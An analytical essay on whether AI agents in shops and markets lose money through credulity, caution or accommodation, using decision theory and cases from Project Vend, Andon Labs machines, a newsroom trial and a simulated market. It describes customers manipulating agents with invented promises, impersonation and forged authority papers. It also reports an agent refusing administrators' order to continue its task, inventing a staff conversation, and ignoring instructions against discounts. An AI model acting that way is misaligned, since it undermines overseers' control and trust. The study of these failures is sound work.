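# Are AI agents in negotiations and markets exploited through too much trust or too much caution?

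## How trust and caution can each cost an agent money

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to act for someone rather than only answer questions. Agents that trade send messages, make offers and complete transactions for a shop, a shopper or a company. In a 2025 trial called Project Vend, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, where customers persuaded it to give discounts. The person or agent on the other side of a deal is called the counterparty.

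Counterparties have often outdone AI agents in negotiations and markets. This is exploitation when a counterparty gains at the agent's expense by using a consistent weakness in how the agent decides, so that the same move would work again. Opinions differ on whether the weakness is that agents believe too much of what they hear, guard too heavily against bad outcomes, or give way whatever they believe. The difference matters because a warning about liars may help an agent that believes false claims, but will probably do little for one that never believed them.

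### The terms of a deal

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of bargaining between language models, introduces the basic quantities with the sale of a kilogram of rice. The buyer could get the rice elsewhere for $2.00 and will pay no more than that, while the seller could sell it elsewhere for $1.00 and will take no less. These limits are called reservation prices, and the $1.00 gap between them is the surplus, which a deal divides between the two sides. At $1.50, each side gains 50 cents. At $1.90, the seller gains 90 cents and the buyer gains 10. The buyer is still better off than with no deal, and so can mistake a poor bargain for a success.

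Usually neither side knows the other's limit, so an agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible limits before it hears the other side's claims. In one of the study's scenarios, a rice buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, with every value equally likely, so the buyer's average guess is $1.65. Suppose the seller says the rice cost $2.00. How far the buyer should move its guess depends on how often a seller with lower costs would say the same thing. If every seller would say it, the claim carries no information and the guess should stay at $1.65.

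Credulity is believing a claim more strongly than the evidence and the speaker's incentives justify. An agent that believes a supplier with a good record and nothing to gain from lying is not being credulous, even if the supplier turns out to be wrong.

An opening figure can also act as an anchor, pulling the final price towards it without changing anyone's beliefs about costs. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that in negotiations between model agents, the final price followed the first proposed price closely but was only weakly related to how much the agents cared about price. A related weakness, first-proposal bias, is accepting the first workable offer instead of comparing offers.

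Caution, or hedging, means accepting a lower average return to limit the worst outcome. A cautious agent may have sensible beliefs and still earn less than it could, just as a householder who judges the risk of fire sensibly still pays an insurer more than the expected loss. Accommodation means giving way to a request or an opening price without being convinced by it. An accommodating agent may have sound beliefs and calculations but not act on them.

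Miceli-Barone and colleagues treat words such as "believe" and "trust" as metaphors for patterns in what the models write and do. The argument depends only on those patterns.

### Known and unknown odds

The ordinary way to choose under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays $100 with probability one half has an expected value of $50. This rule requires a single probability for every event that matters. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a rational chooser will act as if it had such probabilities even when there are no frequencies to base them on.

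In 1961 the economist Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a thought experiment that seems to break this theory. Urn I contains 100 balls, red and black, in an entirely unknown mix. Urn II contains exactly 50 red and 50 black. A player names a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. When the bet is on red, however, they would rather draw from Urn II, and when the bet is on black they would also rather draw from Urn II. (Ellsberg had this from putting the question to many people informally, not from a controlled experiment.)

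No single probability fits these choices. Preferring Urn II for both red and black implies that each color has a chance below one half in Urn I, but every ball there is red or black, so the two chances must add up to one. The players are showing ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Ellsberg expected to find it wherever information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and his examples included the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. A shop's agent faces roughly the same situation when a new customer tells it a story it can't verify.

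Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, turned the pattern into an exact rule. The chooser holds a set of priors instead of one. For each option it works out the expected utility under every prior in the set and keeps only the lowest figure. It then picks the option whose lowest figure is highest. Write u(f) for the utility of what option f pays, and E_P for the average under prior P. The two rules are then:

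- Expected utility: the value of f is E_P[u(f)], for one prior P.
- Worst-case rule: the value of f is the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over all priors P in a set C.

If dollars stand in for utility and the set of priors for Urn I runs from 30% to 70% red, a bet on either red or black from that urn is worth $30 at worst. Either bet from Urn II is worth $50 under every prior, so an agent that compares worst cases prefers Urn II for both colors.

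The rule uses the lowest expected payoff, not the lowest possible payoff. Bets on Urn II can also pay nothing, so a player who compared only the lowest possible payoffs would find all four bets equal. Ellsberg pointed out that this is why the older rules, which are based on worst payoffs, cannot explain the choices.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a chooser follows the rule exactly when its preferences satisfy five conditions. Three are standard: a complete and consistent ranking, continuity, and preferring an option that is at least as good in every state. The fourth, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two options with the same sure payoff never reverses the choice between them. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, reflects the value of hedging. It requires a chooser who is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, someone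 might prefer to split the stake on Urn I evenly between red and black because the split pays $50 whichever ball comes out, so the unknown mix of balls no longer matters.

Ellsberg's own proposal was milder. He scored each option as ρ times its expected value under the chooser's best estimate, plus (1 − ρ) times its worst expected value, where ρ measures confidence in the estimate. This gives ordinary expected value when ρ is 1 and the worst-case rule when ρ is 0. He described the attitude as "conservatism, not pessimism". The chooser acts as though the worst were somewhat more likely than its best estimate implies, but does not expect the worst.

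The pure worst-case rule probably overstates how cautious people are. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided money among three assets, two of which paid off with unknown probability. The degree of ambiguity aversion that best fit their choices was mild on average. A model with ambiguity attitudes was the better fit for 42.9% of the people, and a model with a single set of probabilities was the better fit for 44.8%. These results may not apply to language models, but they are a reason to treat the worst-case agent as the extreme end of a scale.

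### One discount, three causes

Suppose a shop's agent sells an item for $15 that cost the shop $10. A customer writes that someone at the shop promised a 40% discount, which would lower the price to $9, but the agent has no record of any promise. The agent can honour the claim or refuse it.

Honouring brings in $9 for something that cost $10, a result of −1 whether or not the claim is true. The result of refusing depends on the truth. If the claim is false, the customer shrugs and pays full price, and the shop makes 5. If it is true, the shop has broken its word to an honest customer, and the lost goodwill makes the result −8. Let q be the probability that the claim is true. The expected value of refusing is then

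5(1 − q) − 8q = 5 − 13q.

Honouring is the better choice only when 5 − 13q falls below −1, which happens when q is greater than 6/13, or about 0.46.

An agent can choose a sensible q by considering who would make such a claim. Suppose that out of every 100 customers, the shop has promised a discount to 5, all of whom mention it, and that 20 of the other 95 falsely claim one. Of the 25 who claim a promise, 5 are honest, so q is 0.2. Refusing is then worth 5 − 2.6 = 2.4, well above −1, so an agent that maximises expected value refuses.

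A credulous agent receives the same message and puts q at 0.9. It calculates that refusing is worth 5 − 11.7 = −6.7, so it honours the claim. That choice is correct given its estimate of q, but the estimate is too high. With 5 real promises per 100 customers, a q of 0.9 would be justified only if fewer than one in a hundred of the other customers invented a promise.

An agent might instead be unable to settle on a value for q and regard anything from 0.1 to 0.6 as plausible. Refusing is then worth between 3.7, if q is 0.1, and −2.8, if q is 0.6, while honouring is worth −1 whatever q is. Under the worst-case rule, the agent compares −2.8 with −1 and honours. It gives the money away to avoid the risk of a larger loss, even though the customer has not deceived it.

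An accommodating agent puts q at 0.2, just as the agent that refuses does, and could work out that refusing is worth 2.4. It honours the claim anyway because the customer asked.

All three agents sell the item for $9. If the true q is 0.2, each of them loses $3.40 per request compared with refusing, or $340 over a hundred requests. Once customers learn that the claim works, more of them invent promises, so q falls towards zero and the loss per request rises towards $6, the full discount.

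Caution can lead an agent to be generous or to refuse, depending on which choice risks the larger loss. With the same range of 0.1 to 0.6, the worst-case agent honours the claim only if wrongly refusing an honest customer costs more than $5. If that cost were $2 instead of $8, refusing would be worth 0.8 at worst, and the agent would refuse. The top of the range also matters. If the agent's plausible values stopped at 0.4, refusing would be worth −0.2 at worst, and the agent would keep its price.

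Ellsberg's milder rule produces a less extreme version of the same behaviour. Suppose an agent's best estimate is 0.2, but it cannot rule out anything from 0.1 to 0.6. If its confidence in that estimate, ρ, is 1/4, a value Ellsberg used for illustration, refusing scores a quarter of 2.4 plus three quarters of −2.8, which is −1.5, and the agent honours. If ρ is 3/4, the score rises to 1.1 and the agent refuses. It switches at a ρ of about 0.35. An agent with the same best guess as the sceptic can therefore still give the discount if it is moderately unsure of that guess.

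### What a transcript leaves open

The log of this sale will contain a claim, perhaps a polite reply, and a price of $9, which is rarely enough to identify the cause. This is an old problem in economics. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrated it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer an even split, which experimenters had interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski described six hypothetical proposers by combining two sets of preferences (one purely selfish, one that weighs both players' payoffs) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, including two who are purely selfish but expect lower offers to be rejected too often.

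The shop example has the same difficulty, with a fourth possible cause besides the three already described. The figures above assume that a customer whose false claim is refused will still pay $15, but an agent might expect that customer to leave. Refusing a liar would then bring in nothing, the expected value of refusing would be −8q, and honouring the claim would be right for any q above 1/8. An agent with q at 0.2 would be correct to give the discount, and its transcript could look exactly like the accommodating agent's.

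More transcripts give limited help in separating what an agent believes from what it values. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, studied what choices under uncertainty can reveal about a decision-maker, and applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choices showed fairly precisely how closely an agent follows expected utility, but they did poorly at separating its beliefs from its values, because a change in one can offset a change in the other and leave the choices nearly the same. Adding choices with known odds should in principle identify the values, but at realistic sample sizes it reduced the uncertainty about them by less than 1%.

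Reading the agent's messages for signs of trust helps only a little. A judge can rate how readily an agent accepts claims it cannot verify, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues do on a scale from 0 to 4, but an agent that writes "of course, happy to honour that" may believe the claim or may just be trying to oblige.

### Two tests that separate the causes

Manski's remedy was to ask people for their probabilities instead of inferring them from choices. In the shop, we would ask the agent how likely the customer's claim is to be true. The credulous agent answers 90%. The accommodating agent answers 20%, and the mismatch between that answer and the sale identifies it. The worst-case agent is harder to identify because it may also answer 20% when asked for a single number. Manski suggested letting people give a range if they prefer, so that someone with a firm estimate can say 20% and someone without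 one can say 10 to 60%. The same format would suit a language model.

A stated probability is only useful if it resembles the belief behind the action. For capable models, the evidence is fairly encouraging. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for both probabilities and decisions in simplified medical diagnosis tasks, then checked whether a nearly rational decision-maker who held the stated probability could have made those decisions. The stated probabilities left out some of what the decisions revealed, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats stated probabilities as a useful guide to direction but not an exact measure. The probability at which weaker models changed their action depended on how equivalent questions were worded, though this effect largely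 disappeared in the strongest models. The difference between answers of 0.2 and 0.9 is therefore informative, but the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 probably is not, even though they fall on either side of the 6/13 threshold.

Asking an agent what it believes also has a limit that better models will not remove. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured models' beliefs and actions separately in simple grid worlds. They caution that such measurements can show whether an action fits a belief, but not why the two don't match. For example, an agent that gives a claim a 0.2 chance of being true and then honours it might be accommodating, cautious or bad at arithmetic.

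The second test looks at what the agent will pay to find out. Before deciding, it may spend $1 on a check, such as a search of the shop's message archive, that reveals for certain whether anyone made the promise. After the check it can honour a true claim (−1) and refuse a false one (+5). Less the fee, the expected value is

5(1 − q) − q − 1 = 4 − 6q.

With q at 0.9, buying the check is worth −1.4, which is worse than the −1 from honouring at once. The credulous agent therefore does not buy it, because it is already nearly sure what the archive will show. The worst-case agent uses the top of its range, where q is 0.6 and the check is worth 0.4. That is better than −1, so it buys the check.

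| Agent | Probability that the claim is true | Without a check | With a $1 check on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value agent | 0.2 | Refuses (2.4 against −1) | Buys (2.8 against 2.4) |
| Credulous agent | 0.9 | Honours (−1 against −6.7) | Does not buy (−1.4 against −1) |
| Worst-case agent | 0.1 to 0.6 | Honours (−1 against −2.8) | Buys (0.4 against −1) |
| Accommodating agent | 0.2 | Honours, although refusing is worth 2.4 | No reason to buy if it will honour regardless |

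These figures are consistent with the general theory. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) defines the value of information to a worst-case chooser as the best worst-case value it can reach with the information, minus the best it can reach without it. He proves that this difference is never negative for perfect information. By his formula, a free check would be worth 2.40 to the worst-case agent in the shop. The standard single-prior formula gives 1.40 for the agent with q at 0.2 and 0.60 for the credulous agent, with q at 0.9. The test works because the $1 price falls between the credulous agent's figure and the other two.

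Neither test is sufficient by itself. The expected-value agent also buys the check, so a purchase suggests caution only in an agent that honours the claim when no check is available. The tests can also miss milder credulity, which an agent's stated probability would reveal. An agent with a single probability buys the check whenever it puts q between 1/7 and 5/6, so one that wrongly puts q at 0.7 would buy the check if it could and honour the claim if it couldn't.

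The prediction is less firm for the accommodating agent. If it would honour the claim whatever the check showed, checking would only add $1 to its loss. But some agents may give way because they have no grounds for refusing, and such an agent might pay for the check to find some. A cleaner test is to give the agent the result for free and have it show that nobody promised a discount. The credulous agent and the worst-case agent then both have q at zero, and both refuse. An agent that still sells for $9 is giving way for some reason other than belief or doubt about the claim.

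The test is fair to a cautious agent only if the check reveals the whole truth. In *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, Pasichnichenko and Kops ran experiments with people and found that information can have negative value when it makes hedging against unknown odds impossible, and that the value people put on information varied with their ambiguity aversion. An agent that plans for the worst case might therefore decline a partial check, such as a colleague's vague memory of some promotion, and an experimenter could mistake its caution for credulity.

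## The case for credulity: shops run by language models

The best evidence that agents lose by believing too much comes from real shops. Since early 2025, Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has put language models in charge of vending machines, a retail store and a café, and has let customers message many of the agents directly. Some customers lied to see what would happen, and the agents often acted as if the lies were true.

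Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told CBS News in *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a member of his team had tricked the agent running Anthropic's office shop out of $200 by telling it that it had already committed to a discount. The incident closely resembles the invented discount in the earlier shop example.

There is also a general reason to expect credulity in a shop like this. The agent can't look in the fridge or recognise a face. It learns almost everything from messages and from its own notes, so it has to believe most of what people tell it or it could hardly trade at all. With honest customers that habit costs very little. The pattern in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the shop's second phase, is roughly what this would predict. Newer models became much better at business with people acting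 in good faith, but staff who set out to trick them still succeeded. (Anthropic itself suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems, which is closer to accommodation.)

### How the first shop worked

Phase one ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to Inc. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop, a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Under the part of its instructions that Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius owned the machine, had to make a profit on popular products bought from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

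Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt over Slack with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. It could search the web and email suppliers, though Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler without telling it. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius kept notes on its balance and other facts it would need later.

These limits on memory matter for the $200 discount, because an agent that can't reread everything it has written can't easily rule out having made a promise. In the earlier example, a claimed promise had a 0.2 chance of being true. If the agent had recorded half of its real promises, a claim with no matching entry would have a chance of about 0.11 (2.5 honest claimants against 20 dishonest ones). If it had recorded none, the chance would stay at 0.2. Both figures are far below the 0.46 at which honouring the claim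 makes sense, so at those rates of lying, a poor memory would not justify honouring it.

But Claudius did give discounts to many people who asked. Suppose it had promised one to 40 customers in every 100 instead of 5, and the rest lied at the same rate as before. About 40 of every 53 claims would then be true, and honouring them would be the right choice. An agent that often gives in to requests can therefore make later lies about its promises reasonable to believe, and an observer who saw only that it accepted a false claim would call it credulous.

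The shop lost $200 in its first month, according to ITC.ua. This may be unrelated to the $200 that Graham mentioned, which was the cost of a single trick. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's net worth to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius then sold for less than it had paid.

### Lies that the agents acted on

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Six models ran the machines, more than 500 people used them, and sales passed $14,000. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

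In one case, the software connecting the agent to Slack showed it only each user's name, so people created a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and convinced the agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. A human still had to approve the final purchase, and no order went out. The agent's belief about who was writing was understandable, since the name was the only evidence it had and the copy matched the original. But it should have doubted the instruction, because a genuine employee would have had no good reason to want laptops sold at $5. Andon Labs classifies the incident as a failure of the surrounding software.

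Another customer pretended to have a $1 million budget and asked the agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote an email to the computer science laboratory at MIT asking about licensing terms on behalf of "our client". Human review stopped that email too. The invented budget probably made a difference, but finding research algorithms would be an unusual task for an agent running a vending machine even if the money were real.

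In the second phase of Project Vend, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent that acted as the shop's chief executive. In a vote to name the manager, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Claudius believed a colleague who said, without evidence, that their entire part of the company had voted for that name. The colleague then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take the job back and give it to Seymour Cash, the agent they had planned to install.

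Claudius was credulous to accept the vote count, because the person reporting it was campaigning for the result. Concluding that Mihir had won an office was a different kind of error, because no customer seems to have told Claudius so. Anthropic describes it as blurring the line between naming the manager and choosing one.

A report of shoplifting is harder to classify, because it may well have been true and Claudius's mistakes were in how it responded. An employee told Claudius that several people had been taking items without paying. Claudius asked which items, so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way of finding out who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

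### The newsroom test

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the set-ups from both phases in their own newsroom. Wilkins summarises what followed in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Claudius started with $1,000. At first a human approved each purchase, but later Claudius could place orders of up to $80 by itself. Early on, it told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions".

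Its resistance weakened after about 70 journalists gained access to the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded it over 140 messages to hold an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour promotion with everything free. Another staff member then convinced it that charging for goods at any time broke the newspaper's policy, and prices soon fell to zero. Others talked it into ordering bottles of wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation 5. The console costs several times $80, so a human presumably let that order through.

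Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, stopped the giveaway. Long came back with forged documents in which "the board" suspended Seymour's authority and temporarily stopped all for-profit vending. Seymour argued at first, then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again.

PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), which draws on the *Journal*'s report, gives a slightly different account. It reports that the journalists got prices down to zero twice, first by persuading Claudius to embrace its "communist roots" and then with the fabricated board papers. It also reports that Claudius ended the test more than $1,000 in the red, while Wilkins has it about $1,000 in debt. If that means a balance below zero, the shop lost about $2,000, including its starting money.

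The forged papers are probably the best single piece of evidence for the credulity view, because Seymour had just put an end to free goods and reversed that decision after receiving a false statement about who was in charge. If Seymour would have given way to anyone who asked, Long would not have needed a forgery.

The comparison is still loose. Seymour resisted before it relented, and Long had already persuaded Claudius with 140 messages and no forged documents, so persistence alone might have worked on Seymour too. Nobody tested this by making the same argument at the same length without the forged documents. The first promotion also fits the credulity view poorly. Long persuaded Claudius with an idea for an economic experiment, and it is hard to identify a fact that Claudius had to get wrong to agree.

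### Losses that needed no lie

Anthropic mentions no deception in much of what went wrong in phase one of Project Vend. Customers coaxed Claudius over Slack into providing numerous discount codes, and it let many others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. After one employee made a light-hearted request for a cube, others joined in, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the metal would cost. These customers asked openly for what they wanted, and Claudius could have checked its costs without taking anybody's word for them.

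One exchange from that phase fits the credulity view especially poorly. An employee asked why the shop offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called the point excellent and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It had accepted a true claim that should have stopped the losses, but the claim had no lasting effect on its behavior. Too much trust doesn't explain this, but forgetting may, since Anthropic lists learning and memory among Claudius's main difficulties.

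The most extreme prices came from a "Happy Hour" that a Claude Sonnet 4 agent ran at one of Andon Labs' machines, where it sold everything for $1, including special orders. When a customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was available, the agent added one to the bill for $1. It offered another customer $50 of store credit for $1. A third, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, offered to buy a thousand of those credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit, but agreed to $50,000 after Ben told it to do the sum correctly. It then let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. After a further $13 of orders, he had $48,987 left.

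A defender of the credulity view could reply that Ben did make a claim. Ben presented the purchase as "up-front capital to grow the business", and the agent repeated the idea, calling the deal an incredible investment. On this reading, the agent believed a bad theory of business that it got from its customers. This has some support, because when someone later asked whether the promotion was viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an alert that still described Ben's $1,000 as a major cash injection.

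In the same alert, the agent worked out how bad things were, putting the cost of the promised goods at about $493,345 against revenue of $40. It needed no new information from a customer to see this, only a question that prompted it to look. It asked whether it should revise some of the orders and eventually cancelled them. Andon Labs also found that its agents gave discounts after explicit instructions not to. If the agents simply believed and followed what they were told, they should have given those instructions at least as much weight as a customer's message.

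In phase two, a product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract to buy a lot of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, which had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, enthusiastically proposed to lock in $0.65 for 400 pounds, a total of $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the market price was above $0.65, and the engineer would pay the shop the difference if it was below.

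The shop would lose or gain $60 at the ends of that range. It would break even on average if $0.65 was a fair forecast, and would probably lose if the engineer knew more about onion prices than Seymour did. The engineer had made no false claim, so the episode doesn't fit the credulity view. It doesn't fit the caution view either, because a worst-case agent would have declined rather than risk a loss. Seymour apologised and cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts.

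Staff also tried to profit by buying gold bars from Claudius below the market price. Anthropic doesn't say whether these attempts worked, so they show what customers thought might work but little about the agent.

The table sorts these incidents by what the customer did. The first six involve a claim that was false or had no evidence behind it. In the other seven, the customer mostly asked, proposed or argued.

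| Incident | What the customer did | What the agent did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 discount | Invented an earlier promise | Honoured it | CBS News |
| MacBooks for $5 | Posed as an Andon Labs employee | Agreed; no order went out | Andon Labs |
| Algorithms from MIT | Pretended to have $1 million | Wrote an email that human review stopped | Andon Labs |
| Chief executive vote | Reported votes without evidence | Accepted the vote, then named a staff member chief executive | Anthropic |
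| Newsroom policy | Said that charging broke company policy | Cut prices to zero | Wilkins |
| Newsroom board papers | Forged documents | Made everything free again | Wilkins |
| Newsroom promotion | Argued for it over 140 messages | Announced two hours of free goods | Wilkins |
| Discount codes and free items | Asked | Gave them | Anthropic |
| Metal cubes | Asked for them | Sold them below cost | Anthropic |
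| Cybertruck | Asked if it was on the menu | Offered it for $1, cancelled later | Andon Labs |
| Store credit | Asked for 1,000 credits at the advertised price | Gave $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Andon Labs |
| Onion contract | Proposed it | Agreed, then cancelled | Anthropic |
| Gold bars | Tried to buy below market price | Outcome not given | Anthropic |

False claims clearly worked on these agents more than once, but they don't account for the largest sums. A request alone was enough to get the Happy Hour, with its half a million dollars of promised goods, and the cubes behind the steepest fall in phase one. The largest loss that seems to have involved real money happened in the newsroom. Lies and plain persuasion both contributed to that loss, and neither summary gives the share due to each.

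That the agents believed the false claims is also an inference, because nobody asked them how likely the claims were to be true.

### Customers who were trying to break the shop

The people using these machines were unusual customers who worked at AI companies or in a newsroom. Most had little to lose, and many tried to make the agent misbehave for fun. Andon Labs counted several attempts to fool or misuse its agents on most days at every site. It welcomed these attempts as an easy way to find faults and accepted that they made the shops less realistic.

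With so many attempts, we can't tell from a list of successes how often a lie works. If customers made three attempts a day at each of seven machines for 60 days, they would make 1,260 attempts, and a 1% success rate would still produce about a dozen successes to report. The true rate may be much higher, but we can't calculate it because none of these accounts includes the number of failed attempts.

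There was no control group either, such as a second shop where customers asked for the same favours without lying, or a human shopkeeper facing the same 70 journalists. Each shop ran once, under conditions that kept changing. Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the procedures, and added the second agent. Weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared as phase two went on, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from a model that was harder to fool. Anthropic notes that its staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

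These weaknesses affect the credulity view more than they affect the basic finding. A single agreement on a $5 MacBook shows that an agent can accept a ridiculous deal from an impostor. Finding out whether the impersonation caused the agent to accept would take repeated trials with and without it.

### A café with paying customers

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is a useful comparison because it sells to the public. It opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini model. Human baristas made the coffee, and Mona handled most of the rest, including hiring and stock. Futurism gives the café's starting budget as $21,000. By May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of that budget left, according to the Associated Press (2026). Some of the money probably went on opening costs, since a $13,000 deposit was among the first items on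 Mona's task list.

The errors in the early reports are mostly planning failures. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought thousands of rubber gloves and, when fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

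PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports more costs from Mona's ordering mistakes, which suppliers could benefit from without deceiving it. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. It also sent ten separate orders to one supplier of disposables within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

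Mona's dealings with customers look better than those of the office shops. One customer who wanted to give away coffee paid $952 for 300 vouchers, about $3.17 a cup. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months, which cost the café almost nothing. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first fourteen days, or roughly $330 a day.

Business later fell. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still not making a profit by November. On most days it recorded fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded revenue. Ten purchases at $10 each would bring in $100, less than a third of the early daily average. A café with so little trade would struggle even if every customer were honest, which is a reason not to treat an AI-run shop's losses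 as a measure of how badly people exploited it.

### Refusals and misplaced suspicion

Some incidents contradict the idea that the agent believes whatever it hears. During phase one, a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online in the United States. A credulous agent should have taken the order, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. The sale would have brought in up to $85 before delivery costs, more than two fifths of the $200 that the shop lost that month.

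Accommodation doesn't explain the reply well either, since granting the request would have pleased the customer. Caution might explain it if Claudius feared that the customer wouldn't pay, but it could have asked for the money first. The simplest explanation is that Claudius wasn't looking for profit. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it moved a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It also kept selling Coke Zero for $3.00 after a customer pointed out that the neighboring employee fridge had the same drink for free.

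The agents were sometimes too suspicious instead. CBS News reports that in a simulation before Claudius began work in Anthropic's offices, the agent went ten days without a sale and decided to close the business. It then noticed that a $2 fee was still leaving its account, concluded that someone was stealing from it, and drafted an email to the FBI reporting an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The email was never sent, but when the administrators told the agent to continue its mission, it refused and declared the business dead.

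Something similar happened in the real shop on 31 March 2025. Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a supposed Andon Labs employee. When a real employee told it that no such person existed, it threatened to find another restocking service. It trusted its own false record over the employee's accurate correction. If these agents have a problem with trust, it seems to be that they trust the wrong things, and a general instruction to be more suspicious could make some of these errors worse.

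A later Andon Labs agent did better against a forgery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial in which about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters dealt with Vendo, an agent whose job was to buy supplies for conference attendees. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected it.

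The result is encouraging because a similar trick had worked on Seymour Cash. But Vendo also turned down requests for firearms and marijuana, so it may have rejected the letter because of what the editor wanted rather than because it doubted the signature. To show that it could recognise a forgery, Vendo would also have to accept a genuine letter making the same request.

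## Buying agents that meet false claims and fast offers

In a simulated market, researchers can repeat a purchase many times and change a single sentence, which gives them the control group that the shops lacked. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which language models act for every buyer and seller. Microsoft released it as open-source software in October 2025. Some of the models tested paid businesses that lied. All the models tested tended to accept the first offer they received, including one that false claims hardly affected.

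### How the market works

A customer's agent starts with a written request, such as one for a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches the market and gets back a list of businesses with short descriptions. It then messages the ones it chooses to ask about menus, prices and amenities. The business agents reply, and any of them can send an order proposal listing the items, quantities and price. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

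Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, and a purchase counts only if it covers all of them. The customer's gain, or utility, is

Utility = V × F − P.

Here V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, F is 1 if the purchase meets every need and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. Buying them for $10 at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music gives a utility of 12. Buying them for $8 at a restaurant without music gives −8, because F is 0 and the customer has still paid $8. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

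The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and contractors, and each market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the search returned the three best matches for each request, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came very close to the highest possible welfare.

### False credentials, invented crowds and rumours

To test resistance to lies, the researchers compared dishonest versions of a business's description with an honest one. One version claimed false credentials, such as a place in the Michelin restaurant guide. Another invented 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third spread fear of rivals by claiming contamination at nearby restaurants. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments the business received.

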